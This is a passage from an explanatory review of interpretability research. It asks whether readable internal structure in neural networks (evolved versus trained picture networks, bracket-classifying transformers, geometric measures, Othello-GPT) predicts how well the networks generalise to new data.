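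The other main evidence comes from weight sweeps, in which Kumar and colleagues vary one weight over a range of values and redraw the picture each time. In the evolved skull network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, and the result still looks like a skull. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, most sweeps distort the picture and break its symmetry. Sweeps that make a recognisable change, such as resizing the apple, tend to change the stem as well. The researchers chose examples that showed each network at its best but were still typical of its other sweeps, and they published all the others.

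Two very small functions show what such a difference can and cannot mean:

f(x) = w·|x|, with w = 1

g(x) = a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x), with a = b = 1

Both return |x| for every input. Changing w to 2 makes f steeper on both sides, but changing a to 2 makes g lopsided. In the terms above, g is fractured because it stores one slope in two places. Yet g still matches f on new inputs, however far they are from the training data.

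The difference matters when the function has to change. Suppose the right answer becomes 2·|x|, and the only new training example is x = 1 with the answer 2. Gradient descent moves w to 2, which makes f right everywhere. It also moves a to 2 but leaves b at 1, because b is multiplied by max(0, −1), which is zero. At x = −1, g still returns 1 when the answer should be 2. Similarly, if all the original training examples had positive x, b would have stayed at its starting value.

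Kumar and colleagues make this argument on a larger scale. Where training examples are sparse, a network can still do well by applying a regularity learned elsewhere, but a fractured regularity may apply only in the region where the network learned it. They therefore expect the damage to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, and AI results in research mathematics now test this prediction. They also expect fracture to make further learning harder and to limit creativity, because small changes to the weights seldom produce sensible variations.

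The skull experiment does not measure generalisation, because training covered every pixel and left no held-out inputs on which one network could do better than the other. The sweeps test how a network responds to changes in its weights, which, as g shows, can be quite different from how it responds to new inputs. The sweeps are more relevant to learning, which changes the weights, but Kumar and colleagues did not train either network on a new task.

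### Pencils, chickens and thumbs

Kumar and colleagues connect the skull with language models by looking for a skill that works in one setting and fails in another. They told GPT-3, a model from 2020, that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things they had. It answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. Addition should not depend on what is being added, so they take this as a sign that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for the two questions.

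GPT-4 answers correctly whatever the objects are. Kumar and colleagues give a more recent example, from a test of GPT-4o in April 2025. The model could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed all three times with the words of a sentence beginning "I am". Each time it replaced "I" with "You" or "We" but also changed "am", which it should have left alone. This is weaker evidence of two separate procedures than it looks, because a list of numbers has no grammar. The model may have used one procedure for both, with a preference for grammatical sentences causing the extra change. Kumar and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe the error as a sign that grammar and instruction-following are entangled.

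GPT-4o's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Again, the ability seems to depend on whose hand is being drawn, although pictures of human hands are also far more common.

Evidence from inside a model is more direct. Kumar and colleagues cite research that found rules tied to particular squares in a network trained on Othello moves. One rule applies only when a piece has just landed on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, whereas a general rule would cover any row of the board. Kumar and colleagues also cite the two pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. They count these pathways as fractured heuristics, but Queloz and Beckmann consider the combination a sound procedure.

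GPT-3 and GPT-4o are now old models, but Sheppard and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Dong and colleagues, in which GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions when the prompts changed in ways that did not affect their meaning. This shows that GPT-5 was inconsistent, but a single mechanism sensitive to wording would produce the same result. They also mention evidence on the other side, including the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. They suggest that a model may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of other topics.

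Behaviour is a poor test of the hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues say that when a newer model stops making a mistake, it may have unified its representation or only filled the gap with more examples. They are right, but this means that a model's failures support the hypothesis, while its successes are only weak evidence against it. Only looking inside the model could settle the question. Stanley says in the interview that he would bet that large models have the problem, but that more evidence is needed.

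### Could the order be hidden?

A layer's units are only one way to describe its activations, so the trained skull might be orderly when described differently. Suppose a tidy layer has two units, x² and x. Rotating its activations by 45° gives two new units, proportional to x² + x and x² − x. Neither is symmetrical, but adding them recovers the symmetrical x² pattern.

In the first of two checks, Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis to redraw each layer of the trained skull along the directions in which its activations vary most. The patterns became slightly tidier but remained far from those of the evolved skull.

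This check is better at detecting left-right symmetry than at detecting an eye or a mouth. A symmetrical pattern such as x² is always uncorrelated with one such as x, whose right half is the negative of its left half, because their products at x and −x cancel. Principal component analysis finds uncorrelated patterns, so it would normally recover x² and x from the two lopsided units. If the trained skull were just a rotated mixture of such patterns, the analysis should have revealed them.

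As a second check, Kumar and colleagues swept weights in random directions, which is equivalent to rotating a layer at random and then changing one weight. The evolved skull still varied sensibly and the trained one still became distorted, so the evolved network's good behaviour doesn't depend on its units happening to line up with meaningful features. A carefully chosen direction in the trained network might still do better, since random mixtures of units are usually harder to read than well-chosen ones. The researchers acknowledge that they could not try every possible transformation.

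Some critics accept that the trained network is a mess but suggest that the mess may be useful in ways we don't understand. Stanley finds this implausible because modular designs have so many advantages in engineering and biology. Those advantages are a reason to expect the mess to do some harm, but we can't infer from them how much harm it does or on which inputs.

### What people selected for

In each generation, Picbreeder's users chose among pictures made by randomly changing a network. If most changes ruined the picture, users would have little worth choosing, and that line of pictures would probably end. Users therefore favoured networks that vary in attractive ways, which is also what the weight sweeps test. Kumar and colleagues regard this selection as a likely cause of the evolved network's good representation. They may be right, but it means that the sweeps compare the two networks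 on a property that only the evolved one was selected for.

Evolution alone does not seem to be enough. Woolley and Stanley reported in 2011 that networks that NEAT evolved towards existing Picbreeder images, without people choosing, ended up with more units and connections than the originals. The Emerging Scholars blog (2025) objects that natural evolution may itself produce entangled representations, since many genes influence many of our traits. Kumar and colleagues can accept this and still hold that searching without a fixed target helps.

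*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces Picbreeder's users with AI models that can read images. Each model chooses parents for 20 generations to evolve pictures that resemble familiar objects, then publishes one of the pictures. Comparing the hidden layers of the resulting networks with those of the originals could help show whether human taste matters.

It is harder to say whether the skull result applies to language models. A network trained on one skull has only a single example of symmetry, and its loss does not reward treating the two halves alike. A language model is trained on addition in many settings, and one mechanism that handles them all might be easier to learn than many separate ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether its representation becomes unified at some point, but they leave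 this for future work.

### Wiring and depth

Other researchers have begun to study the same pictures. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomised most of its weights, and trained it by gradient descent. Many of the hidden patterns came out symmetrical, though less clean than the originals. Gradient descent can therefore find some of this structure when the wiring favours it.

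They also developed a way to find suitable wiring. When two units in a layer have nearly the same pattern, the method removes one of them, retrains the network and repeats. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. The best number of layers was different for each picture.

To score a network, Do and colleagues changed each nonzero weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. Their pruned networks scored between 0.05 and 0.28, and the evolved originals apparently between 0.57 and 0.86. Networks pruned with three standard methods scored zero on every picture, even with the same number of weights left. A weight with no effect on the picture also passes, which is an obvious weakness of the score. Do and colleagues did not test any of the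 networks on held-out data.

Their explanation is that regular solutions make up a larger share of all solutions at the right width and depth. The mathematics is less convincing than the experiments. They say this share approaches 100% at the best size, but their upper bound at that size is below 5% even for the simplest case they list.

They also trained a single network to draw three pictures, with the same pruning, and the readable units disappeared. This result is relevant to the question of many skulls, although the pictures showed different objects and so had less in common than three skulls would.

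A 2026 undergraduate thesis by Kevin Xu, which Sheppard and colleagues describe briefly, applies total variation to the hidden patterns. This measure adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 scores 1, while 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 7. The measure detects the fine detail in the trained skull but not asymmetry, since the first row scores only 1 despite being completely lopsided.

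### Rewarding regular activations

In 2026, Sheppard and colleagues proposed a way to get more regular representations from gradient descent. Two of the team, Lehman and Stanley, also co-wrote the skull paper. They train a second network, an autoencoder they call a unified factored organizer (UFO), alongside the main one, and reward the main network for having activations that the autoencoder can compress.

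For a picture network, let r be the list of one hidden unit's activations at every pixel, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let r̂ be the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild that list. The main network then minimises

loss = L_task + λ·L_aux

where L_task is the usual error in the picture, L_aux is the average of (r̂ − r)² over all the hidden units and pixels, and λ sets the strength of the reward. The autoencoder has to squeeze all 65,536 activations through just two numbers, so it can rebuild a unit's pattern only if the pattern belongs to a small family. The rescaling prevents the main network from reducing L_aux simply by shrinking its activations.

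The autoencoder also learns, so it could adapt to irregular patterns instead of discouraging them. Sheppard and colleagues therefore update it only on the activations it already rebuilds best, here a quarter of the pixels for each unit. They also keep λ at zero for the first 1,000 steps so that the main network can start learning the picture. In a second version, the autoencoder compresses a whole layer's activations at one pixel into four numbers.

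Both versions produced butterfly networks with more symmetrical hidden units than ordinary training did. The first version also produced many near-duplicates, which are regular but not unified, since a unified representation would encode each pattern once. Both networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, and some runs with other starting weights or settings failed to draw it properly at all. Sheppard and colleagues compared the patterns by eye and reported no weight sweeps, so we don't know whether these butterflies vary as gracefully as the evolved one.

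The second experiment does have a held-out test. A two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97, in which 1 ÷ 2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is one more than 97. There are 9,312 such problems, and the transformer trained on half of them. It was slow to generalise to the rest, the delay known as grokking. Sheppard and colleagues recorded how many training steps it needed to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out half, and took the median of eight runs. They applied the reward either to hidden units or to attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each earlier token:

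| What the autoencoder compressed | Steps with weight decay | Steps without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs succeeded) |
| A layer's attention weights for one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| One hidden unit across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs succeeded) | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's hidden units for one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |

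The best version needed about 12 times fewer steps with weight decay and 114 times fewer without it. These figures somewhat overstate the practical gain, because the autoencoder adds computation to each step and Sheppard and colleagues tuned its settings by trial and error. They used only one strength of weight decay, partly because the ordinary transformer generalised reliably with it after about 100,000 steps.

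### Does regularity cause generalisation?

The division experiment is better causal evidence than the skull, because Sheppard and colleagues changed the pressure on the activations and then measured performance on held-out problems. It shows that a reward for compressible activations can make a network generalise sooner on a task with a regular solution. In independent work in 2026, Kazanskii also found that transformers generalised about twice as fast with a penalty on activations that departed from a few main directions.

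It is less clear that regularity made the difference. Sheppard and colleagues also tried an autoencoder with fixed random weights, which could not learn any regularity from the transformer. When it compressed a whole layer for one problem at a time, the transformer still generalised two to three times sooner than with weight decay alone. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making it harder to memorise separate answers. A poorly suited constraint can also do harm. When the random autoencoder compressed single attention weights across problems, seven of the eight runs failed to generalise within 150,000 steps.

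When the autoencoder learned from every activation, including the irregular ones, the medians were 38,000 to 79,000 steps. The selective version was faster in each case, which suggests that it matters which patterns the autoencoder learns. But the version that most closely copies the skull comparison, by making each hidden unit regular across all inputs, was the slowest of the four selective versions when trained with weight decay and usually failed without it. The largest gains came from attention weights, which the picture networks do not have.

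Every run without the reward also eventually reached 99%, so on this task the reward affected only how soon the network generalised. The held-out problems used the same 97 numbers as the training problems. The method currently needs inputs of a fixed length, and its fastest version also needs a place in the autoencoder for every possible problem, which is impractical for a language model.

Sheppard and colleagues want interpretability researchers to judge the quality of representations as well as describe them. But they say nobody yet understands good representation well enough to tell a fractured network from one that is merely alien to us, and they do not claim that an unreadable representation must be bad.

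## Predicting behaviour on new data from a network's internals

Researchers can look for signs of good representations by experiment, even without a theory of what makes them good. They train many networks on the same task, measure some internal property of each network on familiar inputs, and check whether it predicts how well the network does on unfamiliar ones.

### Brackets that fit two rules

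Li and colleagues designed their bracket experiment for this purpose. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j brackets of a string. The counting rule accepts a string if the two numbers are equal at the end. The nesting rule also requires that o(j) never be smaller than c(j) along the way. The rules disagree about the string "())(":

| Position | Bracket | o(j) | c(j) | o(j) − c(j) |
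|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because the third bracket is a closing bracket with no earlier opening bracket left to match. The researchers call such a position a violation. Familiar strings can also contain violations, but only if they fail both rules, as "()))" does.

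The 270 networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. The researchers trained 15 networks for each of the 18 combinations, varying the starting weights and the order of the training data. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Two-layer networks mostly leaned towards it, and three-layer networks varied widely.

The researchers then looked at the end of each familiar string, where the network classifies it, and recorded how each attention head divided its attention among the brackets. In "())(", the third bracket is the violation. A head would single it out by giving it 0.7 of the attention and each of the others 0.1, or by giving it almost none and sharing the attention among the others. The researchers counted a head as tracking nesting if it did either on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained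 both violations and other brackets.

Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the new, badly nested strings. Many of these networks leaned towards nesting anyway, which makes the result less impressive. Of all the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head, so a search for one would have missed about a third of them.

A stricter test used networks that were not used to fit the predictor. The score below is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, the predictor was fitted without any networks that matched the test network in both depth and weight decay.

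| Predictor | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| A head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings alone gave the best forecast when those settings were familiar, but evidence from inside the network gave a better one when they were new. The five statistics, which included the average position of a head's attention and its largest single weight, predicted slightly better than the pattern that a person can recognise, although none of them is defined in terms of nesting.

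### A sign of the rule that can work against it

To find out whether the networks used these patterns, Li and colleagues made every attention head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. Accuracy on new strings often changed much more, rising in some networks and falling in others. A network's change on familiar strings only weakly predicted its change on new ones, with a correlation of 0.24.

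A network can check nesting even with flat attention, as Wen and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1 and a closing bracket as −1. At each position, a first layer with flat attention can compute the average so far, which for "())(" gives

1, 0, −1/3, 0

A ReLU unit that computes max(0, −average) turns these into

0, 0, 1/3, 0

A second layer with flat attention can average these numbers at the end of the string. The average is 1/12, and any average above zero means that the string contains a violation. This method needs two layers, which is consistent with the one-layer networks failing to learn nesting. It also explains how a network can follow the rule without any head that visibly tracks it.

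Most heads that tracked nesting were one of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends to violations. A sign-matching head attends to violations if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and to the other brackets if it doesn't. Among networks with a nesting head, 81% had the sign-matching type, 9% the violation-detecting type and 8% both.

Networks whose heads were sign-matching on the new strings became better at rejecting bad nesting after the ablation. Those heads indicated that a network had the nesting rule, but they hindered it in applying the rule. Networks with violation-detecting heads became worse, as expected if they used those heads.

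These results come from sorting heads by their behaviour on new strings, but a forecaster would only have their behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on new ones. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on new strings, so the heads used for the forecast were not generally harmful.

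Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching pattern is either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings. They doubt that it is left over from an early stage of training, because weight decay makes it more common.

### Turning statements into questions

The same study examined 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get every training sentence right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

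Li and colleagues looked for a head in the first three layers that gave more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 networks. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary is also the first, so the pattern fits both rules equally well. It still had some predictive value. The published rates imply roughly these numbers of networks:

| | Usually moved the main auxiliary | Usually moved the first auxiliary |
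|---|---|---|
| Head found | 45 | 14 |
| No head found | 8 | 12 |

Overall, 67% of the networks favoured the main auxiliary. The figure was 76% among networks where the head was found and 40% among those where it wasn't. The head was found in 85% of the networks that favoured the main auxiliary (the detection rate) and 54% of those that didn't (the false-alarm rate), which gives measured values for the earlier calculation about empty searches. Failing to find the head is informative, but 8 of the 20 networks without it still generalised by the grammatical rule.

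Ablating these heads changed performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and performance on familiar sentences not at all.

### Whether a reading needs causal support

Many interpretability researchers accept a reading of a network only if an intervention confirms it. Someone who applied that standard using only familiar strings might have dismissed the nesting heads, because flattening all attention reduced performance by just 0.6%. They would then have lost a useful way to predict the network's behaviour on new data.

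Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair to a different tolerance of painkillers. A doctor can use hair colour as a warning without assuming that it causes the difference. Similarly, forecasting a network's behaviour only requires that the pattern and the rule occur together in networks of that kind. Repairing a network requires finding a cause, because removing a pattern that merely accompanies a fault will not fix the fault.

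Relying on correlation requires a population of comparable networks whose behaviour on new data researchers already know. Such a population is easy to produce for small bracket classifiers but very expensive for large language models. The correlation may also weaken when training changes, as it did when it fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

Causal evidence can still improve forecasts, particularly about individual answers. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether a model's internals could be used to tell when its answer is wrong. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B on five kinds of task. In one, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits, which takes two comparisons.

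Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts by finding the part of the activations that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. The researchers copy that part from a new question into several questions that the model has already answered correctly. Suppose the new question is about an item that costs 5, with a lower limit of 2, so the intermediate result should be "above". If they copy it into a question about an item that costs 1, with limits of 3 and 9, the answer should change from no to yes, because the item now passes both comparisons. If such copies usually have the expected effect, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new question is right.

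The researchers tested this on prices in an unfamiliar currency format. The scores give the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one:

| Method | Familiar format | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| A probe at the end of the question | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| A probe on the intermediate results | 0.955 | 0.693 |
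| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probes gave the best predictions on familiar questions but lost most of their advantage on new ones. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings across the five tasks. It requires a known procedure for the task and was less useful on familiar multiple-choice exam questions, whose subjects share little beyond their format.

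Huang and colleagues also found parts of early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. These parts probably hold intermediate results that the model computes whether or not it answers correctly. Causal influence is therefore not enough to predict behaviour, and the question-forming networks show that it is not necessary either.

### Networks that lean on single units

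An older measure of a network's internals doesn't require knowing the task's rule. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set more and more units to zero in random order and recorded how quickly accuracy on the training images fell. If accuracy goes 100%, 90%, 80%, 50%, 10% as units are zeroed, the average is 66%. A network whose accuracy goes 100%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 10% averages 36% and depends more on each unit.

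Networks that memorise should be more fragile than networks that learn a rule. Storing separate answers takes up more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to destroy something the network needs. Networks trained on random labels were indeed more fragile than those trained on true labels.

The pattern also held without random labels. Among 200 networks of one design trained on CIFAR-10, the more fragile ones generally did worse on test images. In another 192 networks, covering 96 training settings, the correlation between robustness to ablation and test accuracy was 0.914. Using robustness to choose among 48 settings, which required no held-out images, gave a test accuracy on average one percentage point below the best available.

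All the test images came from the same source as the training images, so these results don't show how networks handle unfamiliar kinds of input. Robustness to ablation can also be misleading. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, encourages a network to keep spare copies of what it stores. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout on random labels were robust to ablation up to about the fraction of units that dropout had switched off, but became fragile beyond it.

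The same study tested one kind of readability. A unit is easy to label if it responds to a single class, and the researchers measured this with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5.

More selective units were not more important. In a small digit classifier, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and the later layers showed no clear relationship. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective.

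This is evidence against treating easily labelled units as a sign of quality, but a class is only one kind of concept. Bau and colleagues had found that networks with more concept detectors did better on a separate task, recognising human actions. Morcos and colleagues point out that those networks also differed in depth and number of units, which could explain both the extra detectors and the better performance.

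### Fewer dimensions, better accuracy

Other researchers have looked at the shape that a whole layer's activations form. The intrinsic dimension of this shape is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe its points without losing much information. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, even if it twists through a space of 512 dimensions.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from each point's two nearest neighbours. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to them. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows roughly as r^d, which gives

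P(r₂/r₁ > m) = m^(−d)

Half of all points therefore have a ratio above 2^(1/d). That is 2 on a line but only about 1.07 in ten dimensions, where the two neighbours are almost equally far away. The estimate for N points is

d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

The researchers applied this to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In the last hidden layer, which had between 512 and 4,096 units, the estimated dimension ranged from about 12 for the most accurate network to about 25 for the least accurate. Its correlation with test error was 0.94 overall and 0.99 among ResNets. A network trained on shuffled labels kept a high dimension in that layer.

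Principal component analysis would have missed this. For one network, it needed about 200 directions to cover 90% of the variation, whereas the neighbour method gave a dimension of about 18. A gap this large suggests that the points lie on a curved surface. Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoders similarly needed fewer numbers to describe the more accurate classifiers.

Fourteen networks from three families is a small sample, and the ResNets differed mainly in depth, so depth alone could have put them in nearly the same order. Tracking single networks during training gives better evidence. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which Ma and colleagues trained networks on partly wrong labels. The dimension of the last layer first fell, then rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, while test accuracy rose and then fell.

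It is doubtful, though, whether these estimates measure dimension. In many networks they rise in the early layers and then fall. But Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true dimension cannot rise through a layer that stretches distances between inputs by at most a fixed factor, as nearly all common layers do. The estimate can go wrong in the same way as it would for a ball of string. The string is one-dimensional, but if we sample only a few points from it, each point's nearest neighbours will often be on other strands, and the ball will seem to have three dimensions. The correlation with accuracy may still be real, but it would relate accuracy to the distances between neighbouring points rather than to dimension.

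### More dimensions, better transfer

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They found that networks with more compressed representations did worse on new data, meaning classes the networks never saw in training.

The researchers trained five designs of image classifier on CIFAR-10 with two optimisers, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They then repeated the test with networks of other sizes. All the networks had over 99% training accuracy and 88–95% test accuracy. The researchers froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer to classify images from another dataset, such as CIFAR-100. The probe's accuracy on held-out images measured how well the representation transferred.

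They call the cloud of activations that one class produces an object manifold. A simple measure of its dimension is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. Variances of 4 and 4 give 64 / 32 = 2, while 8 and 0 give 1.

Two further measures concentrate on the parts of the cloud that matter for telling classes apart. They come from a formula for the number of random dimensions in which a flat boundary can still separate the classes half the time:

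N = P·D / [Ψ·(1 + 1/R²)]

P is the number of classes, D is their effective dimension, and R is their spread relative to the distance of their centres from the origin. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1, and is low when a network has compressed its classes more than is needed to separate them. With P = 2, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is 10 when D is 9 and about 13.3 when D is 12. A smaller D therefore makes the familiar classes easier to separate.

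But the networks with larger D and Ψ did better on new classes. These two measures and the participation ratio correlated strongly with transfer across designs, optimisers and datasets, while accuracy on familiar images correlated only weakly and inconsistently.

Both findings can hold because they concern different tasks. Suppose a network is trained to tell dogs from ships. If its last layer gives every dog the same activations, its representation is as compact as possible and works well on new photographs of dogs and ships. But no probe could use that layer to tell a spaniel from a poodle, because the differences between dogs are gone. A layer that also keeps coat and ear shape has more dimensions than the original task needs, and the new task depends on those extra dimensions.

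The measurements differ too. Ansuini and colleagues pooled images from all classes and compared networks of very different accuracy, while Chou and colleagues measured each class separately in networks that were about equally good at the original task. More dimensions are better only up to a point, since untrained networks also have large class clouds and generalise badly. When the new images were noisy or blurred versions of familiar classes, ordinary test accuracy was usually the better predictor.

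Chou and his co-authors then tried their measures on 20 published designs, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet. For RegNet X 1.6GF, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7%, but D fell from 11.35 to 9.19, and a probe's accuracy at recognising types of aircraft fell from 40.4% to 23.0%.

The measures clearly indicated which weights to choose for 14 of the 20 designs, and the researchers checked these forecasts on nine image collections. The forecasts were right in 92 of the 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with better ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time across all 20 designs. The 73% figure overstates the value of the measures, because they indicated the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same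 126 comparisons, or 67%. For the two largest vision transformers, the forecasts were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons. The controlled CIFAR-10 experiments are therefore better evidence for the measures than the published models are. Other geometric measures did about as well, with between 62% and 76% of forecasts right.

### When the evidence for a decision changes

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, compare how a network reaches its decisions on old and new images. For each image, they list how much every channel (a grid of units that look for the same feature) contributes to the score for the correct class. This list is the decision pattern. The shift for a new image is

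shift = 1 − cos(p, p̄)

where p is the image's pattern and p̄ the average pattern for its class in training. If two channels contribute 3 and 1 on average but 1 and 3 for a new image, the cosine similarity is 6 / 10 = 0.6 and the shift is 0.4.

Across several image classifiers and datasets, the shift correlated with the increase in loss from training to new images, and nearly all the correlations were above 0.8. Part of this correlation is built in, because the contributions approximately add up to the score for the correct class, and the loss depends on that score. However, the correlation is not guaranteed, because the cosine ignores the total size of the contributions.

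The measure requires the new images and their correct labels, and anyone who has both can check directly whether the network is right. The measure is therefore more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one. Deng and colleagues trained a network on digits whose colour revealed the correct label, then tested it on randomly coloured digits. The shifts formed several separate groups, a clue to why the network failed that accuracy alone would not have given. The researchers attribute the groups to different colours activating different patterns.

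### Which structures predict, and whether people can read them

Each successful predictor applies to a particular kind of new data. Robustness to ablation and a low-dimensional last layer both predict accuracy on more images of the same kind. Variety within each class predicts transfer to new classes, and a nesting head predicts one particular way of extending a rule. A network can do well by one of these measures and badly by another, so no single internal property indicates good generalisation.

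None of these studies compared people's ratings of how readable whole networks are with the networks' performance on new data. Indirect evidence suggests that readability itself does not reliably predict that performance. The units that were easiest to label by class were no more important than others. The geometric measures work even when no one knows what any individual direction means, and five attention statistics computed without reference to brackets did as well as heads that visibly tracked nesting.

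A readable pattern does have one advantage over those statistics. The researchers had to fit the statistics to networks whose behaviour on the new strings they had already recorded, but anyone who understood the two rules could look at the nesting heads and guess which strings a network would reject and why.

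## Where readable structure and good generalisation come apart

Li and colleagues could compare attention patterns with behaviour because they knew both bracket rules in advance. Researchers also know the exact structure of board games, street maps and planetary orbits, so they can look for it inside a network, then test the network on odd games, blocked streets or unfamiliar solar systems.

### A board inside a list of moves

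In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts a legal next move from only the list of squares played so far, without being given the board or the disc colours. It has eight layers and about 25 million weights, and its main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves.

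The researchers trained probes to recover the contents of each square from the network's activations. When they edited the activations to match a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. So the network represents the board and uses it. These first probes had a hidden layer, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes also work if they use the "mine or theirs" labels described earlier. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven language models trained on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

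Othello-GPT cannot simply be reproducing memorised games. There are about 1.9 billion ways to play the first twelve moves, so most new games soon differ from all 20 million in the training set. Even so, more than 99% of the network's predictions are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) used a stricter measure, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. This stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58.

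The way the network works out the board is less tidy. It seems to rely on many rules that each cover a few squares, like the rule for A4 that Kumar and colleagues cite, although the researchers who found these rules could not exclude a compact general method alongside them. The design of a transformer may make such rules hard to avoid. A person updates the previous board after each move. Othello-GPT mostly settles its board at around layer 5, and information only moves upwards through the layers, so the finished board from move 20 is not available when layer 1 processes move 21. The network has to rebuild each board from the list of moves within a few layers, and applying many local rules at once may be a practical way to do it.

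This patchwork generalises well because random play visits every part of the board, so training can fit a rule for each part. Championship games are less varied because good players avoid bad moves. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared Othello-GPT trained on random games with a version trained on championship games. Both networks predicted legal moves, and probes could read the board from both. The researchers then replaced some of the moves in each game with other legal ones. The network trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, but the championship network failed immediately, a difference that the probes had not revealed.

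A program can make legal moves without tracking the board, as an example from Vafa and colleagues shows. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only if the column is already full. A better test is whether a network makes the same predictions after two openings that lead to the same board. For most such pairs, the Othello network trained on championship games made different predictions.

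### A street map and the taxi's place on it

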